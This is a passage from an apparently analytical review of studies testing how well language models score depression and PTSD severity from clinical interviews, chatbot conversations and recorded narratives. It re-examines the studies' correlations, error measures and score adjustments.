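On the HAM-D, all five models ranked patients well, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 and average errors of 3.2 to 4.4 points. On the HAM-A, four of the models had correlations above 0.9, but Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of 0.62 and an average error of almost 17 points.

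Vail and colleagues conclude that the models give stable rankings but apply a different severity threshold from the human raters, which produces a systematic offset. They base this partly on the mean absolute error, which can't show an offset because it doesn't distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low. Their two forms of intraclass correlation are better evidence, because an offset lowers only one of them. For Llama 4 Scout on the HAM-D, the form unaffected by offsets is 0.84 and the other is 0.74. Together with the RMSE, these figures imply an offset of about 3.5 points.

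The offsets also varied between the two sets of interviews. By the same calculation, Gemini 3 Pro's HAM-D offset was about 0.4 points in the eating disorder interviews and 4.4 in the depression study. Llama 4 Scout's was about 4.7 and 1.6. A correction based on one set would have been wrong for the other. The human raters may partly explain this, since the criterion was the median of two or more raters' scores in the eating disorder interviews but initially a single rater's score in the depression study.

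Human raters can also score consistently too high or too low. In *Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment*, raters scored simulated patients an average of 0.52 points per MADRS item above the severity the designers had set, or about 5 points over the ten items. However, the simulation may have made some patients sound worse than intended.

Models tended to score insomnia and anxiety too high. *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* reports that ChatGPT also scored insomnia too high in interviews with ten actors. To reduce such errors, Vail and colleagues added an expert's working rules to the prompts, such as not counting sleeplessness that clearly has an outside cause. With these rules, DeepSeek R1's correlation rose from 0.80 to 0.88, and the average error fell for GPT OSS and Llama 4 Scout but rose for the other three models. The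 abstract gives 0.877 as the absolute agreement reached with the rules, but in the results this number is DeepSeek's ordinary correlation. DeepSeek's absolute agreement stayed at 0.774, and the highest for any model on the combined HAM-D interviews was 0.844.

Vail and colleagues see ADAPTS as an assistant that could help train raters and spot inconsistent scores. They also suggest that it could correct human ratings, based on a small test in which a senior clinician re-scored the interviews with the largest disagreements without seeing the earlier scores. Across those interviews, the system's totals differed from the clinician's by a combined 22 points, and the original raters' totals differed by 26. They don't report the number of interviews, and a single patient could account for the 4-point difference. Because the test included only interviews with large disagreements, it also couldn't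 detect mistakes that the system and the rater shared.

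## The same people in two kinds of interview

Models agreed closely with trained raters on the MADRS interviews and much less closely with participants' own questionnaires on the DAIC interviews. But the two sets of interviews involved different people, scales and models, so it is hard to tell how much the type of conversation mattered. Li and colleagues (2025, since revised) interviewed the same 110 students in two ways. One interview covered the student's life history, including background, relationships, health and strengths. The other used set questions about symptoms of depression.

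Three models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B) read both transcripts and judged ten items from each. Nine were the symptoms of major depression in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The tenth was whether those symptoms caused serious distress or difficulty in daily life. For each item, the model looked for evidence from the last two weeks, answered yes or no, rated its confidence from 1 to 9 and copied out the remarks it had relied on. If an item never came up, the model was instructed to answer "no" with a confidence of 9, as if the person had firmly denied it.

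For both transcripts, the criterion was the symptoms recorded in the structured interview. With the life-history transcript, a model often had to infer symptoms from answers to questions about other topics. One student, asked about hobbies, mentioned club soccer and a skiing trip, and the model correctly concluded that the student had not lost interest in things. Another brought up chronic fatigue when asked about the biggest challenges in life.

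### Mirror and Non-Mirror evaluations

Criterion contamination occurs when the information used to make a prediction also influenced the score used to check it. If a manager sees applicants' aptitude test results and later rates their work, the test may seem to predict good work partly because the results influenced the ratings. In depression research, the overlap can come from the interview questions. If an interviewer asks about sleep and scores the answer, a model given the same answer bases its prediction on evidence that was also used to produce the score.

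Li and colleagues call this a Mirror evaluation. Kebe and colleagues' study is an example, because its raters asked about the MADRS symptoms and then supplied the scores that the models had to match. In a Non-Mirror evaluation, such as one that uses the life-history interviews, the conversation isn't built around the scale. By this definition the DAIC studies are also Non-Mirror, since Ellie doesn't administer the PHQ-8.

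These are the results for the number of symptoms each student had, checked against the structured interview:

| Model | Correlation, structured interview | Correlation, life history | R², structured interview | R², life history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.16 |

With the life-history interviews, GPT-4 Turbo's typical error (RMSE) was about 1.6 symptoms, only slightly below the error of about 1.8 from giving every student the average count. Llama had the highest correlation on these interviews but no better R² than GPT-4o, which suggests that it ranked students fairly well but got the level or spread of the counts wrong. The sample is too small to say which model was best, since the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 Turbo's correlation runs from 0.46 to 0.69.

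The students had also filled in the PHQ-9, so Li and colleagues could compare the models' scores with a measure that came from neither interview. For this comparison, they gave the models the PHQ-9's items and answer choices.

| Model | Correlation, structured interview | Correlation, life history | Rank correlation, structured interview | Rank correlation, life history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
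| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

By ordinary correlation, the structured interview's large advantage almost disappears. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the overlap with the criterion had inflated the first set of results. However, the rank correlations are 0.06 to 0.11 higher for the structured interview with all three models. Differences of that size could be chance with 110 students, and the three models aren't independent confirmation because they used the same interviews. Still, it is safer to describe the results from the two kinds of interview as about equal than as equal.

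### Does 0.90 measure reliability or validity?

Li and colleagues argue that the 0.90 from the Mirror evaluation is a reliability figure and the 0.57 from life history is a validity figure. Reliability is how consistently a procedure gives the same score, for example when two people score the same interview. In their view, a Mirror evaluation measures reliability because it treats the model as a second scorer of one interview. Validity is whether the score measures what it is supposed to.

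They support this with typical values from psychology. Reliability often falls between 0.70 and 0.90. Validity is usually above about 0.50 when both measures use the same method, and above about 0.30 when the methods differ. By those standards, 0.57 is impressive.

However, the size of a correlation doesn't show what kind of comparison produced it. The original PHQ-9 study found a correlation of 0.84 between patients' own totals and a professional's telephone ratings, even though the professional had asked the questions again. Typical correlations also don't show how accurate scores must be for use in a clinic. A correlation of 0.57 is high for this kind of research but still leaves large errors for individual students.

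The study's design is the better argument for calling 0.90 a reliability figure. A clinician who conducts a structured interview also scores it from the answers. If a second clinician scored it from the recording, both would be using the same evidence, and nobody would call their agreement contaminated. A second rater should agree closely with the first, and a model that didn't would be of little use for checking MADRS ratings in a drug trial.

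But scoring the same recording is an easier test than repeating the interview. A new interviewer may ask different follow-up questions, and the person may answer differently on another day. HealthDay's *Diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026) describes a review of 46 studies in which researchers repeated standardised diagnostic interviews, with a pooled kappa of 0.69. Kappa for a diagnosis isn't directly comparable with a correlation between symptom counts, but the review shows that results vary between repeated interviews, even for the kind used as a criterion. The model's 0.90 doesn't include that variation.

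The PHQ-9 results fit the second-rater interpretation well. The count from the structured interview itself had a correlation of only 0.58 with the PHQ-9, so a model that copied the interviewer's scores perfectly would also get 0.58. If a model's scores are related to the PHQ-9 only through the interviewer's count, the expected correlation is the product of the two:

0.90 × 0.58 = 0.52

GPT-4 Turbo's actual figure was 0.53, down from 0.90. A human second rater's figure would have fallen by about as much, because the interview and the questionnaire don't agree very closely in this group. The fall therefore doesn't mean that the model was worse at reading the interview than it had seemed.

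The same calculation for the life-history interviews gives 0.57 × 0.58 = 0.33, well below the 0.55 that GPT-4 Turbo reached. GPT-4 Turbo's life-history scores seem to contain information about depression that the PHQ-9 also captures but a count of yes-or-no symptoms misses, such as how often someone feels low. This supports the scores' validity more strongly than the comparison with typical values does. The check is only rough, because the models answered different questions in the two comparisons.

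The life-history interviews also nearly always included direct questions about sleep and appetite, two of the scale's ten symptoms. To see whether these questions explained the result, Li and colleagues left out one symptom at a time. Leaving out sleep lowered the correlation by about 0.04, and leaving out appetite hardly changed it. They didn't leave out both together, but two symptoms with such small effects are unlikely to account for most of a correlation of 0.57.

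The comparison can't separate the effects of contamination and coverage. The structured interview covered everything in the criterion, whereas the life-history interview left some symptoms out. One student described healthy eating habits in the life-history interview but reported a change in appetite in the structured one. The model's "no" counted as an error, although it was a reasonable reading of what the student had said. Some of the gap between 0.90 and 0.57 comes from such missing information.

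### Wrong symptoms, useful totals

On individual symptoms, GPT-4 Turbo did poorly with the life-history interviews. Its accuracy was 79%, but its precision was 0.37 and its recall (another name for sensitivity) was 0.40. If these two figures refer to "yes" answers across all the judgements, they also show how common the symptoms were. The model's errors consist of symptoms it missed and symptoms it wrongly reported:

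error rate = share present × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

0.21 = share present × [0.60 + 0.40 × 0.63 / 0.37]

The share present is therefore 0.21 / 1.28, or about 0.16, which is one symptom in six. With 110 students and ten symptoms each, the 1,100 judgements would divide up roughly like this:

| | Symptom present | Symptom absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "yes" | 72 | 123 |
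| Model answers "no" | 108 | 797 |

A program that answered "no" every time would be right in 920 of the 1,100 cases, or 84%, and would beat the model by about 5 percentage points.

The figures for the other two models also give a share of 0.16. The published average of 1.83 symptoms per student gives a slightly higher share, 0.18, which would make the program right 82% of the time. The assumption about "yes" answers may not hold exactly, because the paper reports an F1 of 0.52, while a precision of 0.37 and a recall of 0.40 give an ordinary F1 of 0.38. At least one of these figures must be a different kind of average. But the conclusion about accuracy doesn't depend on the exact share, since the average symptom count also supports it.

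The program that always answers "no" would give every student a total of 0, so it couldn't rank anybody. GPT-4 Turbo could, even though most of its "yes" answers were wrong. This is possible because a total counts symptoms without regard to which ones they are. Here is an invented example with four students:

| Student | Symptoms present | Model's "yes" answers | Correct "yes" answers | True total | Model's total |
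|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low mood, tiredness, guilt, concentration | low mood, sleep, appetite, distress | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | sleep, tiredness | sleep, concentration | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | appetite | tiredness | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only two of the model's seven "yes" answers are correct, and seven symptoms are present, so its precision and recall are both 0.29. Yet its totals are correct for every student. A model could produce these results if it detected that the first student was struggling but couldn't identify the specific symptoms. Real totals are less exact, but wrong answers can still cancel out within a student as long as students with more symptoms tend to get more "yes" answers.

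Li and colleagues found that leaving out any one symptom had little effect on the correlation, which is consistent with this explanation. A high total from such a conversation may therefore give a clinician reason to ask further questions, but the list of symptoms behind it is a poor guide to which ones the person has.

### Removing doubtful "yes" answers

The models' confidence ratings offered a way to reduce false positives. Li and colleagues changed every "yes" with a confidence below 0.5 to "no", and left all the "no" answers alone. (The models gave ratings from 1 to 9, so the team presumably rescaled them first.) The results for the life-history interviews improved for all three models:

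| Model | R² before | R² after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

This filter can only lower a student's total. Since the totals became more accurate, many of the "yes" answers it removed must have been false positives. The correlations also rose, so the filter did more than lower every total by the same amount.

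The filter raised R² the most for GPT-4o, probably because GPT-4o overcounted symptoms the most. It gave 1.33 "yes" answers for each symptom present, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4 Turbo (recall divided by precision). With the structured interviews, the filter raised R² by only 0.01 to 0.03.

False positives often came from distress that had already passed. Students who talked about getting better, or about a family history of mental illness, sometimes got a "yes" for a current symptom. A filter removes such an answer only if the model gave it low confidence, and it doesn't recover missed symptoms, which made up nearly half of GPT-4 Turbo's errors by the estimate above. Li and colleagues also tested the filter on the same 110 students, so its benefit for new people is uncertain.

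### Few severe cases and older models

The students were about 20 years old on average, and two-thirds were women. Few were severely depressed. Half the students scored 4 or less on the PHQ-9 and three-quarters scored 8 or less, below the usual cut-off of 10. Correlations tend to be lower when scores vary little, which may explain why even the structured interview and the PHQ-9 correlated at only 0.58. The study provides little evidence about whether a model could distinguish moderate from severe depression.

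The models are also out of date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4 Turbo in its API, and OpenAI plans to remove the last GPT-4o versions on 14 January 2027. A newer model won't necessarily agree better with people's own scores. *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (2024), which Li and colleagues count as a Mirror evaluation, found slightly lower agreement with self-report for GPT-5.

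*Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger Non-Mirror test on a newer model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS 120B. The model estimated how likely each patient was to be at high risk of depression from transcripts of 1,108 ordinary visits to a family doctor. Its AUC was 0.77 for identifying patients who had scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. At the threshold the team chose, the model flagged 74% of the 253 patients who had scored 10 or more, but about six in ten of the patients it flagged had scored below 10.

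The recordings were from 2002 to 2006, and the transcripts contained many errors. The model reached an AUC of 0.74 using only the words of doctors and other staff, the same as using only the patients' words. Some doctors may already have known about a patient's depression and been discussing its treatment. If so, part of the model's success came from cases the doctors had already identified.

### Estimating PHQ-9 scores from chatbot conversations

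People who talk to a mental health chatbot are more likely to describe their symptoms than patients seeing a doctor about something else. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) used conversations with Ash, a chatbot made by their employer, Slingshot AI. The 3,953 users had completed the PHQ-9 before their first conversation. A model had to estimate each user's total PHQ-9 score from only their first week of messages.

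The team trained a model rather than prompting one. They took Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model, and replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that produces a single number. Few of the 3,111 users in the training data had low scores, so the team added 2,413 users who had no PHQ-9 score and used model estimates instead. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 521 of these estimates, all below 10, and an earlier version of the team's own model produced the rest. The final estimate was the average from two trained models.

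On 422 users kept back for testing, the MAE was 3.98 points, the correlation 0.67 and the AUC 0.88. Predicting the average score for everyone would produce an MAE of about 5 points, if scores follow a bell curve with the published spread. The extra training data helped mainly at the ends of the scale. It reduced the overall MAE by only about 0.1 points, but when each severity band was weighted equally, the error fell from 4.67 to 4.26.

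At the cut-off of 10, sensitivity was 92% and specificity 64%. But 80% of the test users had scored 10 or more, so flagging everyone would give an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.92 for the model. Kappa, which allows for this imbalance, works out at about 0.57, close to Med-PaLM 2's 0.55 on the PHQ-8. Of the users the model placed below the cut-off, a third had actually scored 10 or more.

The estimates were also pulled towards the middle, as they often are when training aims to reduce average error:

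| Users' own PHQ-9 score | Users | Placed in the right band | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 (minimal) | 29 | 1 | 6.43 |
| 5–9 (mild) | 54 | 31 | 3.13 |
| 10–14 (moderate) | 92 | 46 | 3.37 |
| 15–19 (moderately severe) | 120 | 54 | 3.12 |
| 20–27 (severe) | 127 | 51 | 5.04 |

The model placed 76 of the 127 people with severe depression in a lower band. Most were only one band too low, but a service that used the estimates to decide whom to contact urgently would miss many of them.

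Tieleman and colleagues suspect that some of the errors come from the questionnaires. They had Claude Opus 4.8 compare 750 users' answers with their conversations, and it judged that the conversation contradicted the score in 10% of cases overall and 33% among users with minimal scores. About a quarter of these users had answered 0 to every item, and some of them probably clicked through the form without reading it. But the paper reports no human check of these judgements, and a language model that exaggerates symptoms would find false contradictions mostly among people with low scores.

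Every version the team compared included Ash's replies, so it is also unclear how much of the information came from the users. A reply can summarise what someone has said, or ask directly about a symptom, which would make the conversation more like a structured interview. If Ash had access to the PHQ-9 answers, its replies could have revealed them.

The system is meant to monitor people who don't fill in questionnaires, but everyone in the test had filled one in, and those who don't may talk about their symptoms differently. The test also used only one score per person, so it didn't show whether the model can detect someone getting worse. According to the paper, a change of 5 points on the PHQ-9 is generally considered meaningful, and the model's average error is not much smaller than that. All seven authors work for Slingshot AI and own shares in it. Outside researchers can't repeat the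 analysis because neither the conversations nor the code is public.

The result probably doesn't extend to general-purpose chatbots. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which of 766 ChatGPT users had scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Their best AUC was 0.59, which they concluded was too weak for screening. Their program used the frequency of different kinds of words, so a language model that read the conversations might do better. But even among users who scored 10 or more, only about 6% of conversations concerned mental health, so they provide much less evidence than a week of talking to Ash.

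## PTSD severity from trauma interviews and recorded narratives

Most of the research so far concerns depression, and there is less evidence on PTSD. In the first PTSD study, by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, Med-PaLM 2 missed most of the people who screened positive on the PCL-C. Later researchers studied people with known traumas. Some used long interviews in which a clinician asked about every PTSD symptom, and others used short recordings of people talking about their lives with no interviewer present.

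### Clinician interviews at a public hospital

For *Automating PTSD Diagnostics in Clinical Interviews* (2024), Tu, Powers and colleagues collected 411 diagnostic interviews with 336 people recruited in the waiting rooms of a publicly funded hospital. Doctoral-level clinicians or supervised doctoral students conducted the interviews, which averaged an hour and a half and included the CAPS-5. The team could compare models with clinicians on 322 of the interviews.

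The models had to reproduce much of the clinician's record. For unwanted memories, a model rated from 0 to 4 how distressing the memories were and gave the number of times they had occurred in the past month. A fixed rule then combined the two answers into a symptom score from 0 to 4. The process had four steps:

1. Two speech recognition programs transcribed the recording, because one got more words right and the other could tell the speakers apart.
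2. A matching program compared the transcript with the list of interview questions to find where the clinician had asked each one.
3. GPT-4 or Llama 2 received the relevant passages and the permitted answers, and returned an answer with a short reason. GPT-4 also saw scored examples, but Llama 2 didn't, because longer prompts made it worse.
4. The rules turned these answers into symptom scores.

The table shows how often the models exactly matched the clinician in the CAPS-5 part of the interview.

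| | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, mostly of intensity | 60% | 47% |
| The same ratings, grouped as 0, 1, or 2 and above | 69% | 61% |
| Frequencies and other numbers | 64% | 56% |
| Scores calculated by rule | 69% | 60% |

The grouped ratings matter for diagnosis because a CAPS-5 symptom counts as present at a score of 2 or higher. By the paper's measure of bias, about three quarters of Llama 2's wrong ratings were too high. GPT-4's wrong ratings were too low slightly more often than too high. Tu and colleagues don't report agreement on the CAPS-5 total or on the diagnosis, so these results are hard to compare with the correlations in other studies.

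GPT-4's accuracy varied widely between symptoms. The last column shows the share of interviews with a score for the symptom that also include its frequency. Interviewers can skip the frequency question when someone denies a symptom, so a low share suggests that few people had the symptom.

| Symptom | GPT-4's score exactly right | Frequency recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless behaviour | 90% | 24% |
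| Distressing dreams | 88% | 39% |
| Flashbacks | 86% | 34% |
| Gaps in memory of the event | 81% | 36% |
| Unwanted memories | 63% | 64% |
| Being constantly on guard | 57% | 72% |
| Feeling distant from others | 56% | 61% |
| Sleep problems | 56% | 72% |
| Avoiding thoughts of the event | 55% | 68% |

GPT-4 was most accurate on the symptoms that the fewest people seem to have had, such as dreams and flashbacks. Much of that accuracy probably came from recognising a plain "no", which is easier than deciding whether someone's sleep problem is a 2 or a 3. The published figures don't show how accurately it scored people who had nightmares.

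Questions about timing also caused trouble. GPT-4 was right 50% of the time about when symptoms began and 36% of the time about how long they had lasted. One person said her symptoms had started at about age 12. The clinician knew that she was 52 and recorded 480 months, but the transcript didn't give her age. GPT-4 left the answer blank, while Llama 2 assumed an age and answered 108.

For many symptoms, a CAPS-5 rater decides whether the link to the traumatic event is definite, probable or unlikely. Only definite and probable links count, according to *Long-term PTSD prevalence and associated adverse psychological, functional, and economic outcomes*. GPT-4 agreed with the clinician on this judgement 57% of the time across the eleven symptoms for which Tu and colleagues report it.

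Some of the models' apparent errors were actually clinicians' mistakes. One participant said that something happened about five times a week, and the clinician entered 5 for the month. Both models answered 20 and were marked wrong. Tu and colleagues examined more than 100 errors for each type of answer, sorted them into six kinds, and attributed only two of those kinds to the models. The other four include mistakes in transcription and in matching questions to passages. Better transcripts would probably improve results, but a clinic using such a system would also face these mistakes, so they are not a reason to discount the error rates.

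*Aligning Large Language Models for Enhancing Psychiatric Interviews Through Symptom Delineation* (Chang et al., 2024) tested whether models could find the passages in an interview that revealed symptoms and name those symptoms, but did not test severity scoring. The interviews were with ten North Korean defectors who had symptoms of post-traumatic stress. GPT-4 Turbo came close to the right place in 73 of 102 transcript segments, and a model trained on labelled interviews named the symptoms with an F1 of 0.82. The test set came from only four people.

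### Recordings by World Trade Center responders

The largest PTSD study has much less material per person. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) used recordings by 1,437 people who responded to the 2001 World Trade Center attack and later attended a health programme for responders. Nearly 93% were men, and the average age was 58. Each person sat alone in a room and answered questions on a screen, including "How's the family?" and one about the three worst things in the past five years. The recordings averaged seven and a half minutes and about 700 words.

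Participants also filled in a PTSD checklist, which was the criterion. The paper sometimes calls it the PCL-5, but it had 17 items with answers from 1 to 5, like the older PCL-C.

The team tested eleven language models. With the standard prompt, each model rated four groups of symptoms from 0 to 4: re-experiencing the event, avoidance, dysphoria (low mood, guilt and numbness) and hyperarousal (being on edge). The team combined the ratings into a total. It compared the models with an older program that turns each transcript into RoBERTa embeddings and predicts the total with a regression trained on people's checklist scores.

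| Model | Correlation, no examples | MAE, no examples | Correlation, three examples | MAE, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.441 | 7.89 | 0.438 or 0.475 | 7.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.426 | 10.95 | 0.430 | 15.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.426 | 13.80 | 0.361 | 14.69 |
| o3-mini | 0.383 | 8.81 | 0.350 | 10.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.368 | 11.45 | 0.319 | 19.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.331 | 13.66 | 0.301 | 22.75 |
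| Trained RoBERTa program | 0.421 | 8.01 | – | – |

(The paper gives two different correlations for GPT-5 with examples.)

GPT-5 did best, but its lead over the trained program was small. With 1,437 people, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.441 runs from about 0.40 to 0.48. Llama 3.1 70B ranked people about as well as the trained program, but its average error was almost 3 points larger. Model A in the first section also ranked people well but gave inaccurate scores.

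GPT-5 and the trained program seem to have made different mistakes. Averaging their scores raised the correlation to 0.565, the highest of any combination of models the team tried, so a short recording contains more information about PTSD than either one extracted alone.

### What helped and what didn't

Adding scored example transcripts to the prompt mostly increased the models' errors. The team chose examples from three people, at the 25th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the checklist scores. GPT-4o mini's average error rose by 9 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 8. Three people may be too few to show how words relate to scores, and including one severe case among the three could lead the models to treat severe cases as common.

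Extra reasoning helped models that had a built-in setting for it. At the highest setting, o3-mini's error fell from 9.56 to 8.23 and its correlation rose from 0.388 to 0.422, but it produced nearly five times as much reasoning text. GPT-5's error fell less, from 8.18 to 7.72. Telling a model to think step by step had no consistent effect. It reduced the largest Llama model's error by more than 2 points but slightly worsened the 70B version on both measures.

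Background information had larger effects, though not always good ones. These are Llama 3.1 70B's results without examples, both for the total built from four ratings and for a total the model gave directly:

| Added to the prompt | Correlation, four ratings | MAE, four ratings | Correlation, direct total | MAE, direct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.407 | 13.91 | 0.443 | 11.02 |
| Definitions of the symptom groups | 0.426 | 10.95 | 0.463 | 10.03 |
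| The 17 checklist items | 0.416 | 12.00 | 0.452 | 10.35 |
| The link with 9/11 | 0.402 | 12.10 | 0.470 | 9.66 |
| The interview questions | 0.417 | 16.77 | 0.412 | 12.34 |
| The usual spread of scores | 0.407 | 9.62 | 0.452 | 7.80 |

The last row has the lowest errors. Its prompt included the information that most people score between 17 and 30 and that scores above 50 are rare. This gave the model a rough range for its scores but no information about any individual, and the correlations hardly changed. A clinic could do the same only if it knew how its own patients usually score, because a description of the wrong population would push scores in the wrong direction.

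Direct totals correlated better with the checklist in seven of the eight zero-shot comparisons. The same seems to hold for GPT-5, whose correlation was 0.522 in a later table where the Llama figures match the direct totals. Kebe and colleagues found the reverse for the MADRS.

Kaliosis and colleagues suggest that splitting PTSD into parts adds errors that build up in the sum. They note that the model's four ratings correlated with each other at 0.53 on average, against 0.71 for people's own answers. However, unrelated errors usually partly cancel when scores are added. A simpler explanation is that a seven-minute recording often contains nothing about avoidance or flashbacks. A model that must rate avoidance then has to guess, while a model that gives a single total can base it on the recording as a whole. The weighting could also matter, because giving the four ratings equal weight would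 exaggerate the guesses about avoidance. In the usual version of this four-part scheme, avoidance covers only two of the 17 items, while dysphoria covers eight.

### Predictive redistribution

Kaliosis and colleagues also adjusted the scores after the models had produced them. Their method, predictive redistribution, gives a model's scores the same average and the same spread as people's own scores:

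new score = (model's score − model's average) / model's standard deviation × people's standard deviation + people's average

In a hypothetical example, five people's checklist totals average 30 with a standard deviation of 10. The model's scores for them average 42 with a standard deviation of 4, so they are too high on average and too close together.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | MAE |
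|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own total | 19 | 23 | 26 | 35 | 47 | – |
| Model | 39 | 37 | 45 | 41 | 48 | 12 |
| Model, redistributed | 22.5 | 17.5 | 37.5 | 27.5 | 45 | 6 |

For Person 1, the calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the model's average: 39 − 42 = −3.
2. Stretch the result by the ratio of the two spreads: −3 × 10/4 = −7.5.
3. Add people's average: −7.5 + 30 = 22.5.

Rescaling the model's scores halves the average error but doesn't change how the model ranks people, so it still wrongly puts Person 3 above Person 4. The correlation stays at 0.77, because subtracting a constant, multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant can't change it.

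On the real data, redistribution cut Llama 3.1 70B's error from 10.95 to 8.25 points, while its correlation went from 0.426 to 0.434. The small change in correlation may come from the method's separate square-root transformation, which compresses high scores and can shift an ordinary correlation slightly without changing anyone's rank. GPT-5's correlation supposedly rose from 0.441 to 0.475, a large increase for such a transformation to produce.

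GPT-5's average error, however, got worse, rising from 7.89 to 8.49. Its scores were probably at about the right level already, so stretching them mainly enlarged its mistakes. With a weak correlation, giving the scores their full natural spread is not the way to make errors small. Once the averages and spreads match, the expected squared error is:

2 × (1 − correlation) × variance of people's scores

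Guessing the average score for everyone gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of the scores. Redistributed scores therefore have a larger error than that guess whenever their correlation is below 0.5, as it is for every redistributed result in the paper's tables. Llama's correlation is 0.434, which makes its error 13% larger.

Redistribution produces more high scores. Kaliosis and colleagues adopted it partly because models' scores may otherwise rarely reach a cut-off such as 44. But lowering the cut-off would flag the same people, because redistribution doesn't change the ranking. Both methods require information about the group's real scores, so a result of 8.25 is no longer purely zero-shot.

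### Two people read the same transcripts

To see how well people do at this task, the team had two raters estimate checklist scores from 187 of the transcripts. The raters were graduate students in clinical psychology, supervised by a licensed psychologist, though the paper calls them experts. They first practised on 70 other interviews and saw the true score after each one.

The raters' estimates correlated with the checklist at 0.44. On the same 187 transcripts, the trained program reached 0.45, Llama 3.1 70B 0.53 and GPT-5 0.59. GPT-5's advantage over the raters was statistically clear (p = 0.001), while Llama's was borderline (p = 0.049). The raters' 0.44 isn't comparable with GPT-5's 0.441 for all 1,437 people, because the 187 transcripts were evidently easier for the models.

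The two raters agreed with each other almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96, so careless or inconsistent reading doesn't explain their weak agreement with the checklists people filled in. However, the raters discussed their disagreements after every 50 transcripts, which would have brought their later ratings closer together.

GPT-5's higher correlation means that it predicted participants' scores on the form better than two trainees did, but without CAPS-5 interviews, this comparison can't show whether it also judged PTSD better. *A comparison of the CAPS-5 and PCL-5 to assess PTSD* (2023) reports that military patients in four trials scored themselves higher than the interviewer did on all 20 symptoms before treatment. A rater who scores someone lower than the form does may therefore be applying a clinician's standard.

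The team also checked the reasons Llama 3.1 70B gave for its scores. Three graduate students reviewed 359 of its claims about 50 people. By majority vote, 95% of the claims had support in the transcript, but 11% drew a wrong conclusion from it. The students also judged whether the model had overstated or understated each symptom's severity, but their agreement was so close to chance that the team dropped the question.

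### PTSD or general distress?

A model could reach a correlation of 0.45 just by detecting that someone sounds unhappy. Kaliosis and colleagues tested this possibility on 705 people who had also filled in a questionnaire on negative emotions such as fear and irritability. In this group, the model's PTSD scores correlated at 0.634 with the PTSD checklist and at 0.384 with negative emotion, while the checklist itself correlated at 0.498 with negative emotion.

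A partial correlation estimates the link between two measures among people who are alike on a third. With negative emotion held constant, the link between the model's scores and the checklist is:

(0.634 − 0.384 × 0.498) / √((1 − 0.384²) × (1 − 0.498²)) = 0.55

Most of the agreement between the model's scores and the PTSD checklist therefore remains when negative emotion is held constant. The paper doesn't include the reverse calculation, but holding the checklist constant reduces the link between the model's scores and negative emotion to about 0.10. This means the model's scores reflect little general unhappiness beyond what the checklist also picks up.

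Medical records give weaker support. GPT-5's scores identified people with a recorded PTSD diagnosis with an AUC of 0.753, compared with 0.694 for depression and 0.638 for anxiety. The gap between PTSD and depression is small, but many of the people with depression may also have had PTSD, which would raise the depression figure even if the scores reflected only PTSD. The paper doesn't separate people with both diagnoses from those with depression alone. The scores had almost no correlation with alcohol problems (0.005), but this is a poor test of whether they measure general distress unless distressed people in this group drank more.

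Results from the DAIC interviews are less encouraging. Chen and colleagues had Llama 3.1 decide whether each participant had PTSD, and its F1 was 0.861 among the 42 people they classed as depressed but only 0.419 among the other 147. The higher score is weak evidence that the model can detect PTSD, because flagging all 42 people would have given an F1 of at least 0.85. The published rates fit only one set of counts for that group, in which the model correctly flagged 31 people, made 10 errors and correctly cleared one. Among the other 147, it correctly flagged 13 people and wrongly flagged at least 24.

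The comparison has its own flaws. In DAIC-WOZ, 57 people scored 10 or more, but Chen and colleagues counted only 42 as depressed, so their "non-depressed" group probably included some depressed people. Those with both conditions also had more severe PTSD, which is easier to spot. The prompt listed the symptoms of PTSD but left out the requirement of a traumatic event, because people often don't disclose one in a casual interview. Several of those symptoms, such as poor sleep, poor concentration and loss of interest, are also symptoms of depression, so a model following that prompt could easily confuse the two.

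The World Trade Center responders had all been through the same disaster, so trauma was a likely explanation for their symptoms. This may be why the scores looked more specific there. Lin later found that models' depression ratings also track PTSD scores in the DAIC interviews. Kaliosis and colleagues could have run a similar test by asking GPT-5 for a depression score from each recording and checking whether it predicted PTSD checklist scores equally well.

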